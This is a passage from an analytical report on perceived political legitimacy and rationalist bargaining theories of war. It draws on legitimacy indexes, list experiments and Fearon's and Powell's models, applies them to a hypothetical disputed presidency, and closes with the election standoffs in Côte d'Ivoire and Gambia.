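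Material motives may also explain why people value having a say. Political scientists distinguish input legitimacy, which comes from people's influence over who decides, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) summarizes a laboratory experiment that he and two colleagues designed to compare the two. Participants did a tedious task for a fixed income and were supposed to pay 30 percent of it in tax, which went to organizations on a list of ten. By default, the money went to one organization chosen at random, but participants could pay a little to switch to voting on who got it. In one version of the vote, the most popular organization got everything; in another, the top three got a share; and in a third, each organization's share grew with its votes.

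The more influence participants had, the more they would pay for it, and the more honestly they paid their tax. These results seem to strongly support input legitimacy, but Engel concludes that participants wanted a vote mainly to get the money where they wanted it to go. When asked which organizations would be popular, most correctly expected others to choose ones that they themselves found acceptable. If that motive is typical, some of the president's voters may stop caring about the stolen office once they find that the general funds the same hospitals.

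Enforcers can also lose legitimacy by what they choose to punish. In the first experiment in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, about 530 people considered an authority that punished someone for an act. The group that mostly found the act acceptable rated the authority as less legitimate than the group that mostly thought it wrong. They also said they would be less willing to obey the authority and somewhat more willing to do the same thing themselves. The general would run this risk if he jailed people for possessing a copy of the election results. But the participants only had to say what they would do, and they faced no punishment for saying they would disobey.

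A survey about a real emergency supports the same conclusion. In *Cultural Authority and (Non)Compliance with Public Health Directives*, Hawks (2025) surveyed 1,356 American adults in spring 2022 about the COVID-19 pandemic and found that the perceived legitimacy of public health officials played a pivotal role in whether people followed guidelines. Officials relied mainly on voluntary compliance, so perceived legitimacy could matter more than it does at a roadblock. The survey cannot rule out that people who disliked masks came to think badly of the officials who recommended them.

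### Scoring seventy-two states

None of these experiments measures how much perceived legitimacy a particular government has. Gilley (2006), in *The meaning and measure of state legitimacy*, tried to do this for 72 states with 83 percent of the world's population. He defined a state as more legitimate the more its citizens treat it as rightfully holding and exercising political power, which is what this report calls perceived legitimacy. Like Beetham, he divided it into three components. He then scored each state from 0 to 10, using data from the late 1990s and early 2000s.

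| Component | Weight | What Gilley measured |
|---|---|---|
| Views of legality | 25% | Survey answers about respect for human rights, confidence in the police and confidence in the civil service |
| Views of justification | 50% | Survey answers about how democracy is developing, how well it works and how good the political system is; the share of protests that involve violence |
| Acts of consent | 25% | Turnout in legislative elections; the share of government revenue from taxes on income, profits, capital gains and property |

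Gilley included those taxes because people can evade them more easily than sales or export taxes, so a state that raises a lot of money from them probably has willing taxpayers. Turnout is a more doubtful sign of consent, because Belgium and Australia, which are both in the index, can fine people who do not vote.

Denmark came first with 7.62 and Russia last with 2.27. China came thirteenth, ahead of Britain, France and Japan. Gilley also calculated a score from the six survey questions alone. Egypt came first with 8.64, followed by China with 8.50. Adding turnout, taxes and violence lowered Egypt's score to 5.01. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, resigned in February 2011 after eighteen days of mass protest. The survey answers were about a decade old by then, too old to predict the timing, but few people would have guessed from them that Egypt was more likely than Denmark to have a revolution.

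Gilley acknowledged that fear, repression and a lack of information could distort the scores of authoritarian states, and he recommended also studying each country closely. He weighted every citizen's views equally because he thought nobody could say in advance whose views would matter. That is sensible for comparing 72 countries, but the general's prospects depend much more on the opinions of forty colonels than on those of forty schoolteachers.

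Gilley checked the scores against other facts about the states. They correlated at 0.64 with the World Bank's measure of political stability, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. That is impressive for a social science index, but it partly reflects how he weighted the components. He gave justification half the weight partly because it correlated best of the three with political stability. The scores also correlated at 0.43 with how satisfied people were with their own finances. Gilley found this troubling, because someone who supports the state only because he has a good job is not expressing a view about its right to rule.

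Other ways of measuring legitimacy have produced noticeably different results. Gilley's 52-country update, *State Legitimacy* (2012), describes a rival measure by Mitchell Seligson and John Booth, who count something as legitimacy only if it correlates with certain kinds of behavior. For eight Latin American countries, their scores correlated at only 0.55 with scores other researchers had calculated by Gilley's method.

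Some indexes would be of little use for predicting a crisis because they partly measure the crisis itself. The Fragile States Index bases its state legitimacy indicator partly on people's confidence in state institutions, but also on mass demonstrations, civil disobedience and armed insurgency. The general's score might well get worse on the day the shooting started, which would be too late for a warning.

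### Hidden opposition and sudden revolts

The economist Timur Kuran, in *Now Out of Never* (1991), proposed an explanation for why such crises surprise people. He distinguished the preferences people hold privately from those they express in public, and called misrepresenting one's real view under social pressure "preference falsification". A clerk who hates the government may applaud at rallies to keep his job. His colleagues, who also hate it, see him applauding and conclude that they are alone, so they applaud too.

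In Kuran's model, each person has a threshold, meaning how many others must already be protesting before that person will join. Suppose ten customs officers work at the port in the capital, and nine of them would rather serve the president. They have the following thresholds for going on strike:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

The first officer strikes whatever the others do. Two officers would join if they saw two colleagues on strike, but they see only one, so they and everyone else keep working. A foreign diplomat who visits the port sees only one protester with a placard, who seems eccentric.

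Now suppose the general's men beat up the brother of one of those two officers, and that officer's threshold drops from 2 to 1. He joins the first striker. The other officer with a threshold of 2 now sees two people on strike and joins them, and then the officer who was waiting for three joins too. The strike keeps growing by one until nine officers have walked out. The last officer stays behind because he needs to see ten colleagues on strike and sees only nine.

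Nine of the ten officers preferred the president both before and after the beating, so even a perfectly honest survey would have found the same result on both days. Yet one survey would have been followed by a lone protest and the other by the closure of the port. Predicting the strike would require knowing the officers' thresholds, and an officer may not know his own until he sees his colleagues in the street.

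Kuran applied the model to the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989. A few months after the Berlin Wall opened, a polling institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Only 5 percent said yes, and 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise. Many of them had been in the crowds. *Measuring legitimacy*, a review of such methods, finds that the shakier a regime's legitimacy is, the harder it is to test, and notes that the Arab Spring surprised experts too.

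Surveys taken after a revolution have the opposite bias. Once the old regime has lost, people who were content with it have reason to say they always hated it. Kuran warned that this can make an uprising seem inevitable in hindsight, even though slightly different thresholds would have left the regime in place.

### Asking without getting a direct answer

A list experiment lets people give a sensitive answer without revealing it to anyone. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The first group gets a list of three politicians, and the second gets the same list with the country's ruler added. Respondents say how many of the politicians they support, but not which ones.

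Suppose the first group supports an average of 1.3 politicians and the second an average of 2.0. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should like the original three politicians about equally. The extra 0.7 must come from the ruler, so about 70 percent of people support him. A respondent who answers "two" could mean any two names on the list, so the interviewer can't tell whether that respondent supports the ruler.

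This protection makes the estimate less precise. If 2,000 people answer a direct question and 80 percent say yes, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. A list experiment with the same 2,000 people would have a margin of about 8 points, because the result depends on comparing two averages that both vary by chance. The method also fails to protect anyone who supports everyone on the list or no one, since a count of four or zero reveals their answer. Researchers therefore try to choose the other names so that few people would like all of them or dislike all of them.

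Timothy Frye and three colleagues used the method in Russia for *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017). In early 2015, less than a year after the annexation of Crimea, nearly nine in ten Russians told pollsters directly that they supported President Vladimir Putin. The list experiments put his support at about 80 percent, less than 10 points lower. Frye and his colleagues concluded that most of his popularity was real.

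They also ran placebo versions, which asked about people Russians had no reason to fear criticizing. These lists also showed somewhat lower support than direct questions did. Some respondents may undercount when a list gets longer, whoever is on it, so part of the gap for Putin could come from the method rather than from fear.

Frye and colleagues repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022, which included the first months of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. This time, estimates from the lists put Putin's popularity 10 to 20 points lower than direct questions did, but the placebo lists again came out too low. They could not tell how much of the larger gap was due to people hiding their views.

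The gap in China was much wider. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90 percent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, as in earlier surveys. In their list experiments, support was between 50 and 70 percent. They treated even this as an upper limit, because some people may not trust the list to protect them. Their list experiments also suggested that fear of repression keeps about 40 percent of Chinese citizens from joining protests against the government.

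Undercounting could explain some of the Chinese gap too. If it explains most of the gap, the party is more popular than the lists suggest, but if frightened respondents also lied on the lists, it is less popular. Either way, Gilley's survey-only score of 8.50 for China should not reassure the party much, because it rests on direct questions. Still, the lower figures wouldn't mean that the party is about to fall, since many democratic governments would welcome the support of 60 percent of the public.

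Approval also differs from perceived legitimacy. A Russian may think that Putin runs the country well but that the elections that kept him in office were unfair. An American may think a president is a disaster and still accept his right to hold office. A list experiment could measure perceived legitimacy directly by including a statement such as "the general is entitled to govern until the next election" among three harmless ones.

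### If people obey because there is nobody else

The political scientist Adam Przeworski doubted that perceived legitimacy has much to do with how long regimes last. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), he argued that an organized alternative threatens an authoritarian regime, while a loss of legitimacy by itself poses little danger. Until an alternative exists, a person who hates the regime can only obey it or be punished alone. If Przeworski is right, the general could stay in power for decades while hardly anybody believed in his right to rule, provided that he arrested every organizer early enough.

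This argument, like Hume's example of the hated usurper, is a reason not to infer belief in a government's legitimacy from the absence of unrest. It also offers another explanation of why Gilley's scores correlate with stability. A well-administered state may score well on confidence in the police and also be good at satisfying or disrupting opponents before they organize.

One reply is that perceived legitimacy affects how hard it is to prevent an alternative from forming. The general needs people to tap phones, break up meetings and inform on opponents. If most of the informers think the president won, some will choose not to report meetings they attended. Gilley argues that states without legitimacy devote more resources to holding on to power and fewer to governing, which loses them further support.

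East Germany is a difficult case for the strictest reading of Przeworski. The best-known opposition group, New Forum, was founded in September 1989, two months before the Wall opened, and it did not direct the crowds in Leipzig. On Kuran's account, people could prompt each other to act without an organization, as the customs officers did. Przeworski could answer that East Germans already had an alternative in West Germany, and that thousands were leaving for it through Hungary.

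The Ugandan experiment tests the narrower claim that perceived legitimacy can increase how much people do for a ruler even when they have no alternative. It probably can, because the farmers contributed more under an elected monitor, although the rules did not let them talk and they therefore could not organize against a monitor of either kind. This effect matters to a government that needs honest tax returns and soldiers who will fight hard, but it may matter much less to one that needs only oil revenue and a capital free of unrest.

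### Predicting obedience under strain

Under most of the theories described earlier, even an honest survey of beliefs cannot test whether a ruler has the right to rule. Stilz's theory is a partial exception, because surveys could provide evidence of the affirmation it requires. Williams would object, however, if the general's own broadcasts had produced the answers.

As tests of power, experiments and surveys work best for ordinary compliance, such as paying taxes, following health guidelines or selling coffee through the association. In these cases, each person's decision has small consequences and depends fairly little on guesses about what millions of others will do. If researchers know that people think tax inspectors are fair, they can reasonably expect more honest returns.

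Experiments and surveys predict much less about what people will do in a coup or an uprising, which depends largely on what they expect others to do. No one in the laboratory games risked prison, and the Ugandan farmers could lose only three coins a round. A national survey includes few of the officers whose decisions matter most, and those officers have strong reasons not to answer truthfully. Even a good list experiment estimates only how many people support a ruler, not how many would defend him or what his opponents would need to see before they acted. A government with very low support is probably more exposed to a sudden revolt than one with high support, but these methods can't predict when a revolt will come or whether the garrison will fire.

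Asking people what they expect from others might help. Researchers could put a statement such as "most officers in my unit would refuse to shoot at a crowd" on a list, with the usual protection. But publishing the result could change it. If the officers at the port read that nine in ten of their colleagues secretly preferred the president, several of them might quickly lower their thresholds. The general would therefore have good reason to ban the survey, and the president to exaggerate its findings.

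## Bargaining models: why finding out who is stronger can end in war

The general has banned the survey and refused the recount, and no court in the country can make him accept either. Suppose the president has come home to the mountain province, where the governor has raised an army. Both claimants now have soldiers they could use to find out who would win.

### With no common judge

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke wrote that people who live together with no common superior on earth to judge between them are in a state of nature. They enter a state of war when one of them uses force on another without right, or plainly means to. Locke thought people form governments largely to avoid this state of war, because without a judge even the smallest quarrel is apt to end in fighting. Each side has to judge its own case, and someone unjust enough to injure his brother is unlikely to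 condemn himself for it.

Locke's example was Jephthah, the biblical commander of Israel against the Ammonites. Locke wrote that the two peoples would never have gone to war if a higher court could have ruled on their dispute. There was none, so Jephthah called on God to judge between them and led out his army. Locke called this an "appeal to heaven" and allowed it to conquered peoples too.

Locke did not think that winning a battle proved anyone right, although the phrase "appeal to heaven" makes a battle sound like a trial in which victory is God's ruling. He held that an unjust conqueror gains no right to rule. He wrote that God alone judges who is right, and that each person must decide in his own conscience whether to make the appeal and will answer for that decision on the last day. The appeal gives the injured side permission to fight. For quarrels between a ruler and some of the people,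 Locke also proposed an earthly umpire, the people as a whole. The appeal goes to heaven only if the ruler refuses that umpire, as the general did when he refused the recount.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant wrote that states have no tribunal that could find either side unjust, so the outcome of a war decides where justice lies, as if by a "judgment of God". He also wrote that victory does not decide what is right, and that a peace treaty ends one war but leaves each state free to find a pretext for the next. These remarks seem to conflict, but they are compatible if the first describes how people use the result of a war and the second describes what it proves about who was right. The losers have to live with the outcome as if it were a verdict, because they have no court to appeal to, but they may still think it wrong and go to war again once they have rebuilt their army.

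When people cannot agree on how to decide who is in the right, they fall back on war to test who is stronger. This is a strange way to find out, though, since the two sides could estimate who would win and avoid fighting.

### Blainey on measuring power

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that governments often can't avoid war because they disagree about which of them is stronger. He called war "a dispute about the measurement of power". He compared diplomats to merchants who trade in borders and commercial privileges instead of copper. What a government demands in return for a concession depends on how well it thinks it would do in a war. If two governments both expect to win, each demands more than the other will concede, and the talks fail. Blainey thought that historians who blame a war on the breakdown of diplomacy explain very little, because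 the same contradictory estimates cause both the breakdown and the war.

A government that overrates its army may get no warning until it loses, whereas a country that imports too much can see the deficit in its monthly statistics. The German sociologist Georg Simmel, whom Blainey quotes, noticed this problem in 1904. He thought that exact knowledge of the two sides' relative strength would be the best way to prevent a war, but that people can often get this knowledge only by fighting one.

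Blainey uses the enemies' estimates of their relative strength to explain both why wars begin and why they end. Fighting brings the two estimates together, and once the enemies agree on who is stronger, they can agree on terms. He thought agreement about strength rarely lasts as long as a generation, because memories of the war fade, new leaders blame the old ones for the defeat, and armies and economies change.

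He also concluded that a clear imbalance of power promotes peace, contrary to the traditional view that an even balance does. His evidence was that Europe's most decisive wars tended to precede its longest periods of peace. But in his theory, peace requires only that the two sides agree about their relative strength. A decisive victory can produce that agreement, but two equal armies that know they are equal have just as much reason to settle.

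### Why not settle on the expected result?

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders would fight at all. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would be better off if they agreed in advance on something close to the result they expect. He thought most of the standard explanations failed to address this puzzle. No world government stops states from fighting, but that does not explain why they would choose such a destructive way to settle a dispute. Expecting to gain from a war does not explain it either, because both sides might gain more from a deal.

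Suppose the general and the president are disputing next year's revenue from the country's copper mines, which is worth 100 million dollars. The winner of a war would take all of it, and fighting would cost each side 10 million. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects 40 million from a war, which is 50 million in revenue minus the 10 million cost of fighting. The bargaining range is the set of peaceful splits that leave both sides at least as well off as war, which here means any split that gives each at least 40 million. The range is 20 million wide because that is what the two sides together save by not fighting.

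If both believed that the general had a nine in ten chance of winning, he would insist on at least 80 million, and the president would have nothing to gain by fighting even if the general demanded the full 100 million. The range would still be 20 million wide. Unequal power changes who gets the larger share, but it doesn't make a settlement easier or harder to find.

Now suppose the general thinks he has a 0.7 chance of winning, and the president also expects to win, with a chance of 0.6. At least one of them is wrong, since the two chances should add up to 1. The general will insist on at least 60 million and the president on at least 50 million. Meeting both demands would take 110 million, but they have only 100 million to divide, so no split will satisfy both.

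More generally, let *V* be the value of the prize, *C* the two sides' combined costs of fighting, and *p* and *q* the chance of winning that each side gives itself. A peaceful split exists if

(*p* + *q* − 1) × *V* ≤ *C*

The left side is the value of their excess optimism, which in the example is 0.3 times 100 million, or 30 million. That is more than the 20 million a war would cost the two sides together. If fighting cost each side 20 million instead of 10 million, the general would settle for 50 million and the president for 40 million, so they could agree even though they still disagreed about the odds.

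The formula assumes that the parties can divide the prize and that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake. Fearon also measured the cost of fighting relative to how much a side cares about winning, so a side that cares a great deal has low costs in this sense. Perceived legitimacy can affect both these costs and the chance of winning. If the province's soldiers believe that the general stole the country from the president they elected, they may accept hardships that hired troops would not, and if the general's officers believe it too, he is less likely to win.

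The formula does not include the right to rule. At even odds, a usurper can expect between 40 and 60 million dollars of revenue that belongs by law to the elected government. The president might reasonably object to signing such a deal, even if it is better than a war.

### Why talking does not solve the problem

Blainey blamed false optimism on patriotic moods and on leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. Fearon asked whether sensible people could make the same mistake. He argued that if they reason well and have the same information, they should reach the same odds. A general who learns that the president is confident should wonder what the president knows. Reasonable people can therefore disagree only if each has private information. For the disagreement to end in war, something must also prevent them from sharing that information, since sharing it would reveal a deal that both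 prefer to war.

The two sides cannot settle who is stronger just by telling each other, because each wants a larger share as well as peace. Suppose the president announces that ten thousand trained volunteers are ready to fight. The president would benefit from saying this even if the volunteers did not exist, so the general has no reason to believe it. Fearon proved a version of this for a simple model in which one side makes a demand and the other accepts it or fights. If the second side can first say whatever it likes without penalty, and the first side does not choose its demand at random, then the first side makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the talk does not change the risk of war.

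At other times a side gains by hiding its strength. Suppose the commander of the capital's airport has secretly promised to join the president on the first day of fighting. If the president proved this to the general, the general might offer much better terms, but he would more likely arrest the commander, and the president would lose the advantage.

Fearon thought something similar happened before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far its own army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced how good its troops were, and revealing enough of its plans to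 convince them could have ruined the attack.

Two sides can also go to war when they agree about the odds. Blainey thought this very unlikely, but it can happen if one side misjudges how much the other minds fighting. Suppose both put the odds at even, but the general thinks a war is equally likely to cost the president 10 million or 40 million dollars. The president would settle for at least 40 million in the first case, but for as little as 10 million in the second.

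If the general offers 40 million, the president will certainly accept, and the general keeps 60 million. If he offers 10 million, he has an even chance of keeping 90 million and an even chance of a war worth 40 million to him, for an average of 65 million. A general who cares only about the average will make the lower offer and run a one-in-two risk of war.

Actions can be more convincing than words, but only if a weaker or less determined government would hesitate to copy them. A government can mobilize troops, station soldiers abroad, or make a public promise that would embarrass it at home if it backed down. A weaker or less determined government often hesitates to do these things because they risk war, so a leader may have to risk a war to show that he would fight one.

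The July 1914 crisis shows how little words can do. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but the German secretary of state had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor concealed how strongly he was backing Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Britain's foreign secretary may therefore have seen too late that he needed to warn Germany more strongly.

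Fearon had doubts about part of his own theory. If secret information about military strength mattered much, a leader facing a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that the opponent must be stronger than he had thought. Fearon did not know of a clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders very often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. Disagreements about strength may therefore owe more to the difficulty of predicting a war than to secrets, since two competent staffs can reach different answers from the same information.

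### When both sides know the odds and still fight

Better information would not prevent every war. Suppose the mines will bring in 100 million dollars in each of the next three years, and a war now would decide who gets all of it. Fighting would again cost each side 10 million. The president's chance of winning is 0.5 this year, but it will drop to 0.1 next year, when the general receives combat aircraft he has ordered. Both sides know all of this.

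If they fight now, each side can expect 140 million, which is half of the 300 million in revenue (150 million) minus the 10 million cost of fighting. Both would do better by splitting the revenue equally every year, which would give them 150 million each. But once the aircraft arrive, the general will have no reason to keep to that deal. The president could then expect only 10 million from fighting for the last two years' revenue, which is a tenth of 200 million (20 million) minus the same cost, and would have to accept any offer of at least that much.

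The general can try to make up for this by giving the president all of the first year's revenue. The president would then get 100 million now and 10 million later, for a total of 110 million. That is still 30 million less than the president can expect from attacking immediately.

| | President gets | General gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 140 million | 140 million |
| Equal shares for three years, if the general kept his word | 150 million | 150 million |
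| All of the first year's revenue, then the least the president would accept | 110 million | 190 million |

This is a commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it once it grows stronger. The problem hurts the general too. He would pay another 30 million to avoid the war, but this year's revenue is only 100 million, and the president has no reason to believe a promise to pay the rest later. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising side became dominant.

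The president fears the peace terms that will be on offer next year. Fearon stressed that the weakening side need not expect an attack or think its rival especially greedy. The two sides need not disagree about strength either, since this kind of war happens partly because they agree about how the odds are about to change.

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a general condition for such wars. Bargaining breaks down if one side's power, measured by what it could secure by fighting, is about to grow by more than peace would save. In the example, the general can secure 140 million by fighting this year and 170 million by fighting next year, even though a year's revenue will be gone by then. His power grows by 30 million, while peace saves only the 20 million that the two sides would spend on a war.

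The condition allows for the best outcome the president could get in later bargaining. The figure of 110 million was based on the general conceding as little as possible next year. Even if the president got the whole benefit of avoiding a war then, the total would be 130 million, which is still not enough.

Powell showed that the same condition covers two other problems that Fearon had described separately. One is the advantage of striking first. Fearon compared it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would shoot the other in the back given the chance. If whichever army attacks first has a 0.7 chance of winning the 100 million, each side can expect 60 million from a surprise attack, and no split gives both that much. An equal split would be better for both than an open battle at even odds, but neither could trust the other not to attack first. Fearon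 doubted this often causes a war by itself, since European governments had lived with the same weapons for years before July 1914. He thought it mostly narrows the range of workable deals and so makes other problems worse.

The other problem arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of strength. Suppose the general asks only for a mountain pass. The president might give it up to avoid a war, but once the general held it, he could demand the valley behind it. Finland's leaders had a similar worry in 1939, when they refused to give Stalin some small islands near Leningrad. Fearon later showed that a series of such concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the odds of winning only slightly, but a single concession that changes them a great deal can. Powell calculated how large that change must be in a version of the model where the side giving ground also makes the offers.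 If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, control of the pass would have to change the odds by at least 25 percentage points, and few passes would change them that much.

New weapons, faster economic growth or a lead in advanced AI could shift power quickly. The rising side may be able to prevent a war by giving up some of its new strength. European powers once followed a custom of this kind, in which a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals make compensating gains. If the general canceled enough of his aircraft that the president's chance of winning dropped only to 0.25, the president could expect 40 million from the last two years. Adding the first year's revenue would bring the total to 140 million, the same amount the president could expect from a war. The president would need some way to check that the general had canceled the aircraft. An outside power could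 also enforce the original deal, but to act as Locke's common judge it would need an army as well as the authority to judge.

The expense of keeping the peace can also lead to war, even if nobody's power is changing. Kant warned that standing armies may eventually make peace a heavier burden than a short war, and so tempt a state to attack to end the expense. Powell reached a similar conclusion with a model in which governments must divide their resources between weapons and consumption. He cites a letter that President Dwight Eisenhower wrote in 1953, when the United States was considering how to deter a Soviet Union with a growing nuclear force. Eisenhower feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely would drive the country either to war or to some form of dictatorship.

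### How fighting brings the two sides' estimates together

If wars begin because of mistaken estimates of strength, fighting should correct those estimates. *Rationalist Theories of War*, a set of lecture notes, treats war as fighting and bargaining at the same time. Battles reveal information that speeches cannot, because a government can easily exaggerate its strength in a speech but not in battle.

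In the first example, the general gave himself a 0.7 chance of winning and the president gave himself a 0.6 chance. Suppose they disagree because they don't know whether the general's conscripts will fight. The general has a 0.8 chance of winning the war if the conscripts are loyal and a 0.3 chance if they aren't. He puts the chance that they are loyal at 80 percent, while the president puts it at 20 percent. These beliefs produce the estimates they started with.

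The armies now start fighting over small towns. Loyal conscripts would win three out of four such battles, and disloyal ones one out of four. The general loses the first battle, so he should lower his estimate that the conscripts are loyal from 80 to about 57 percent, and his estimated chance of winning the war to about 59 percent. The president becomes a little more confident. The general now insists on 49 million and the president on 56 million, so they still cannot agree.

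After a second defeat, the general thinks the conscripts are probably disloyal and puts his chance of winning at about 0.45. If the mines are undamaged and each side would still have to spend 10 million to finish the war, he would accept 35 million and the president would accept 59 million. The total is 94 million, so a deal is possible again. Both sides have lost money and lives, and the fighting has revealed roughly the information they could have shared without it if either had been able to trust the other.

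Refusing an offer can also reveal how willing an opponent is to fight. Powell describes models in which one side doesn't know how much the other will accept, so it starts with a low offer and gradually raises it. Opponents who are less willing to fight settle early. Those who hold out show that they are more determined, or at least less averse to war, than those who settled.

The two defeats do not tell anyone who won the election, only how much each claimant can now demand.

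This theory explains short wars better than long ones. Powell cites Fearon's later observation that after a few years the fighters in an insurgency usually understand each other's abilities and determination quite well, yet many civil wars last much longer. Learning can also make a war more likely. In Powell's account, British leaders fought Hitler in 1939 after becoming increasingly sure that he wanted more than they were willing to give. In a model where missing information is the only problem, they would have conceded whatever he needed once they knew what it was.

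A commitment problem can explain why fighting continues after both sides know the odds, but it does not easily explain why the fighting stops. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) hold that a theory of war should also account for peace, which they call Blainey's requirement, and that the existing versions of the commitment problem do not meet this requirement. If the president attacks because nobody can trust the general's promises, it is not obvious why anyone would trust them after six months of fighting, unless one side has destroyed the other. One possible answer is that the fighting removes the cause of the problem. If the president's troops wreck the only airfield that could take the general's new aircraft, the general's power will no longer grow so quickly, and the two sides may be able to make a deal that holds.

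### An office that only one person can hold

Mine revenue is easy to divide, but the country can have only one president at a time. Suppose the office is worth 100 million to each claimant and there is nothing else to divide. Each wants at least 40 million, but one of them has to get zero.

Fearon accepted that this could cause a war in principle, but doubted that it often did. Rivals can usually add money or other issues to a deal, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts among their families without a war. The Franco-Prussian war of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Probably no one considered having the two candidates alternate, but Fearon thought that convention and domestic politics ruled this out, rather than anything inherent in a throne.

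Powell argued that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible. If the claimants were equally likely to win a war, they could toss a coin for the office. Each would then expect 50 million instead of the 40 million that a war is worth, because a coin toss costs nothing. If one were more likely to win, they could use a lottery with the same odds as the war. But the loser would still have his army and could fight anyway. Similarly, arbitration saves two companies the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot then go to court. So Powell treated disputes over indivisible things as another kind of commitment problem.

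His arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't explain why a claimant might refuse a coin toss. An election is already a peaceful way to award an office that only one person can hold, and the general refused to accept the result. A coin toss would give him an even chance of getting what he tried to steal. The president may also have no authority to gamble with an office the voters awarded.

Powell cites Goddard's argument that whether a territory seems indivisible depends on how rivals justify their claims during bargaining. The same could be true of an office. If the president has spent a year telling supporters that no honest person could share power with the general, they may treat any compromise as a betrayal. The deals would still be possible in principle, but the president could lose the province's army by accepting one.

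### Leaders who gain from war

The examples so far have treated each side as a single person who suffers the losses of war and collects the prize. Kant thought this was false of most rulers. A monarch who regards the state as his property gives up none of his banquets, hunts or country houses when he declares war, so he may do it for trivial reasons. Citizens who have to fight, pay for the war and repair the damage will be much more careful. This was one of Kant's reasons for wanting every state to be a republic. Fearon agreed that rulers' private motives matter a great deal in practice, but he left them out because he wanted to know whether rational leaders acting for their whole state would still fight.

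Powell built a simple model of a leader with rivals at home. Suppose that whoever leads the junta keeps four-fifths of its revenue and has to leave a fifth to his colleagues. If they depose the general, he will get only that fifth. They have an even chance of deposing him if he stays at peace, but he would be safe if he won a war. Each side has an even chance of winning, the loser gets nothing, and the war would destroy 20 million of the 100 million at stake.

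If the general wins, he keeps 64 of the remaining 80 million, so a war is worth 32 million to him on average. Under a settlement, he is equally likely to end up with four-fifths or one-fifth of what his side receives, so he expects half of it. He will therefore settle only if his side receives at least 64 million, but the president, who expects 40 million from a war, will not concede more than 60 million. If the general's side were one person, it would settle for 40 million.

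His colleagues are worse off too. In an equal split with the president, the junta would get 50 million. His colleagues could let the general keep 35 million of that and take 15 million themselves, which is more than the 8 million they can expect from a war. But once he has signed the peace, nothing prevents them from deposing him. For Powell, this is also a commitment problem, but within a single government. A similar problem arises if the general fears prison. An amnesty would make him more willing to settle only if he trusted the next government to honor it.

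### Predicting which crises become wars

Governments nearly always have secrets and reasons to bluff, and no world government enforces their agreements. These conditions alone therefore cannot explain why one crisis ends in war and another in a treaty. Fearon accepted this objection, but he thought researchers had to know how bargaining fails before they could ask what makes failure more likely. In the models, for example, preventive war is more likely when power shifts faster or when fighting would bring smaller losses.

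*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) is more pessimistic. It argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The general's offer of 10 million shows why this might be so. Whether the offer leads to war depends on whether fighting would cost the president 10 million or 40 million. If a mediator could easily find out which, the general probably could too, and he would then have offered just enough to keep the peace.

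## Historical record: what coups, disputed elections and wars reveal

In December 2010, the winner of Côte d'Ivoire's presidential election tried to govern from a hotel in Abidjan while his rival kept the palace, the army and the state broadcaster. The winner eventually took power, but about 3,000 people died in the dispute. The winner of Gambia's 2016 election took his oath in an embassy in Senegal and eventually gained power without a battle.

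### Two election winners without an army

In Côte d'Ivoire, the electoral commission declared that Alassane Ouattara had beaten President Laurent Gbagbo. The Constitutional Council, headed by a Gbagbo ally, then annulled votes from parts of the north, where Ouattara was strongest. This raised Gbagbo's share from 45.9 to 51.45 percent. The Security Council had given a UN envoy the job of certifying the election. He certified Ouattara's victory, and the African Union and most foreign governments accepted it.

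ECOWAS, the bloc of West African states, threatened to remove Gbagbo by force but never sent troops. The roughly 10,000 UN peacekeepers already in the country guarded Ouattara's hotel but did not try to put him in the palace. The regional central bank cut Gbagbo off from state accounts, and he struggled to pay his soldiers. In late March, former rebels who had held the north since the 2002 civil war marched on Abidjan for Ouattara. They arrived within days because much of the army did not fight. Gbagbo's best units held out in the city until UN and French helicopters destroyed their heavy weapons.

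Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, had ruled since a coup in 1994. He conceded the day after the presidential election, but a week later he rejected the result, citing a counting error. The electoral commission had already corrected the error, and his opponent, Adama Barrow, still led, by a smaller margin. ECOWAS again threatened force, and this time it assembled an army. Its troops entered Gambia on January 19, 2017, hours after Barrow was sworn in, then paused while two West African presidents tried once more to persuade Jammeh to leave. Gambia's army chief, who had backed Barrow in December and Jammeh in early January, now said his men would not fight.

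| | Côte d'Ivoire | Gambia |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive vote | November 28, 2010 | December 1, 2016 |
| Recognized winner | Ouattara, 54.1% | Barrow, 43.3% |
| Incumbent | Gbagbo, 45.9% | Jammeh, 39.6% |
| Incumbent's forces | Army, elite guards, militias and Liberian mercenaries; no reliable total | About 2,000 soldiers |
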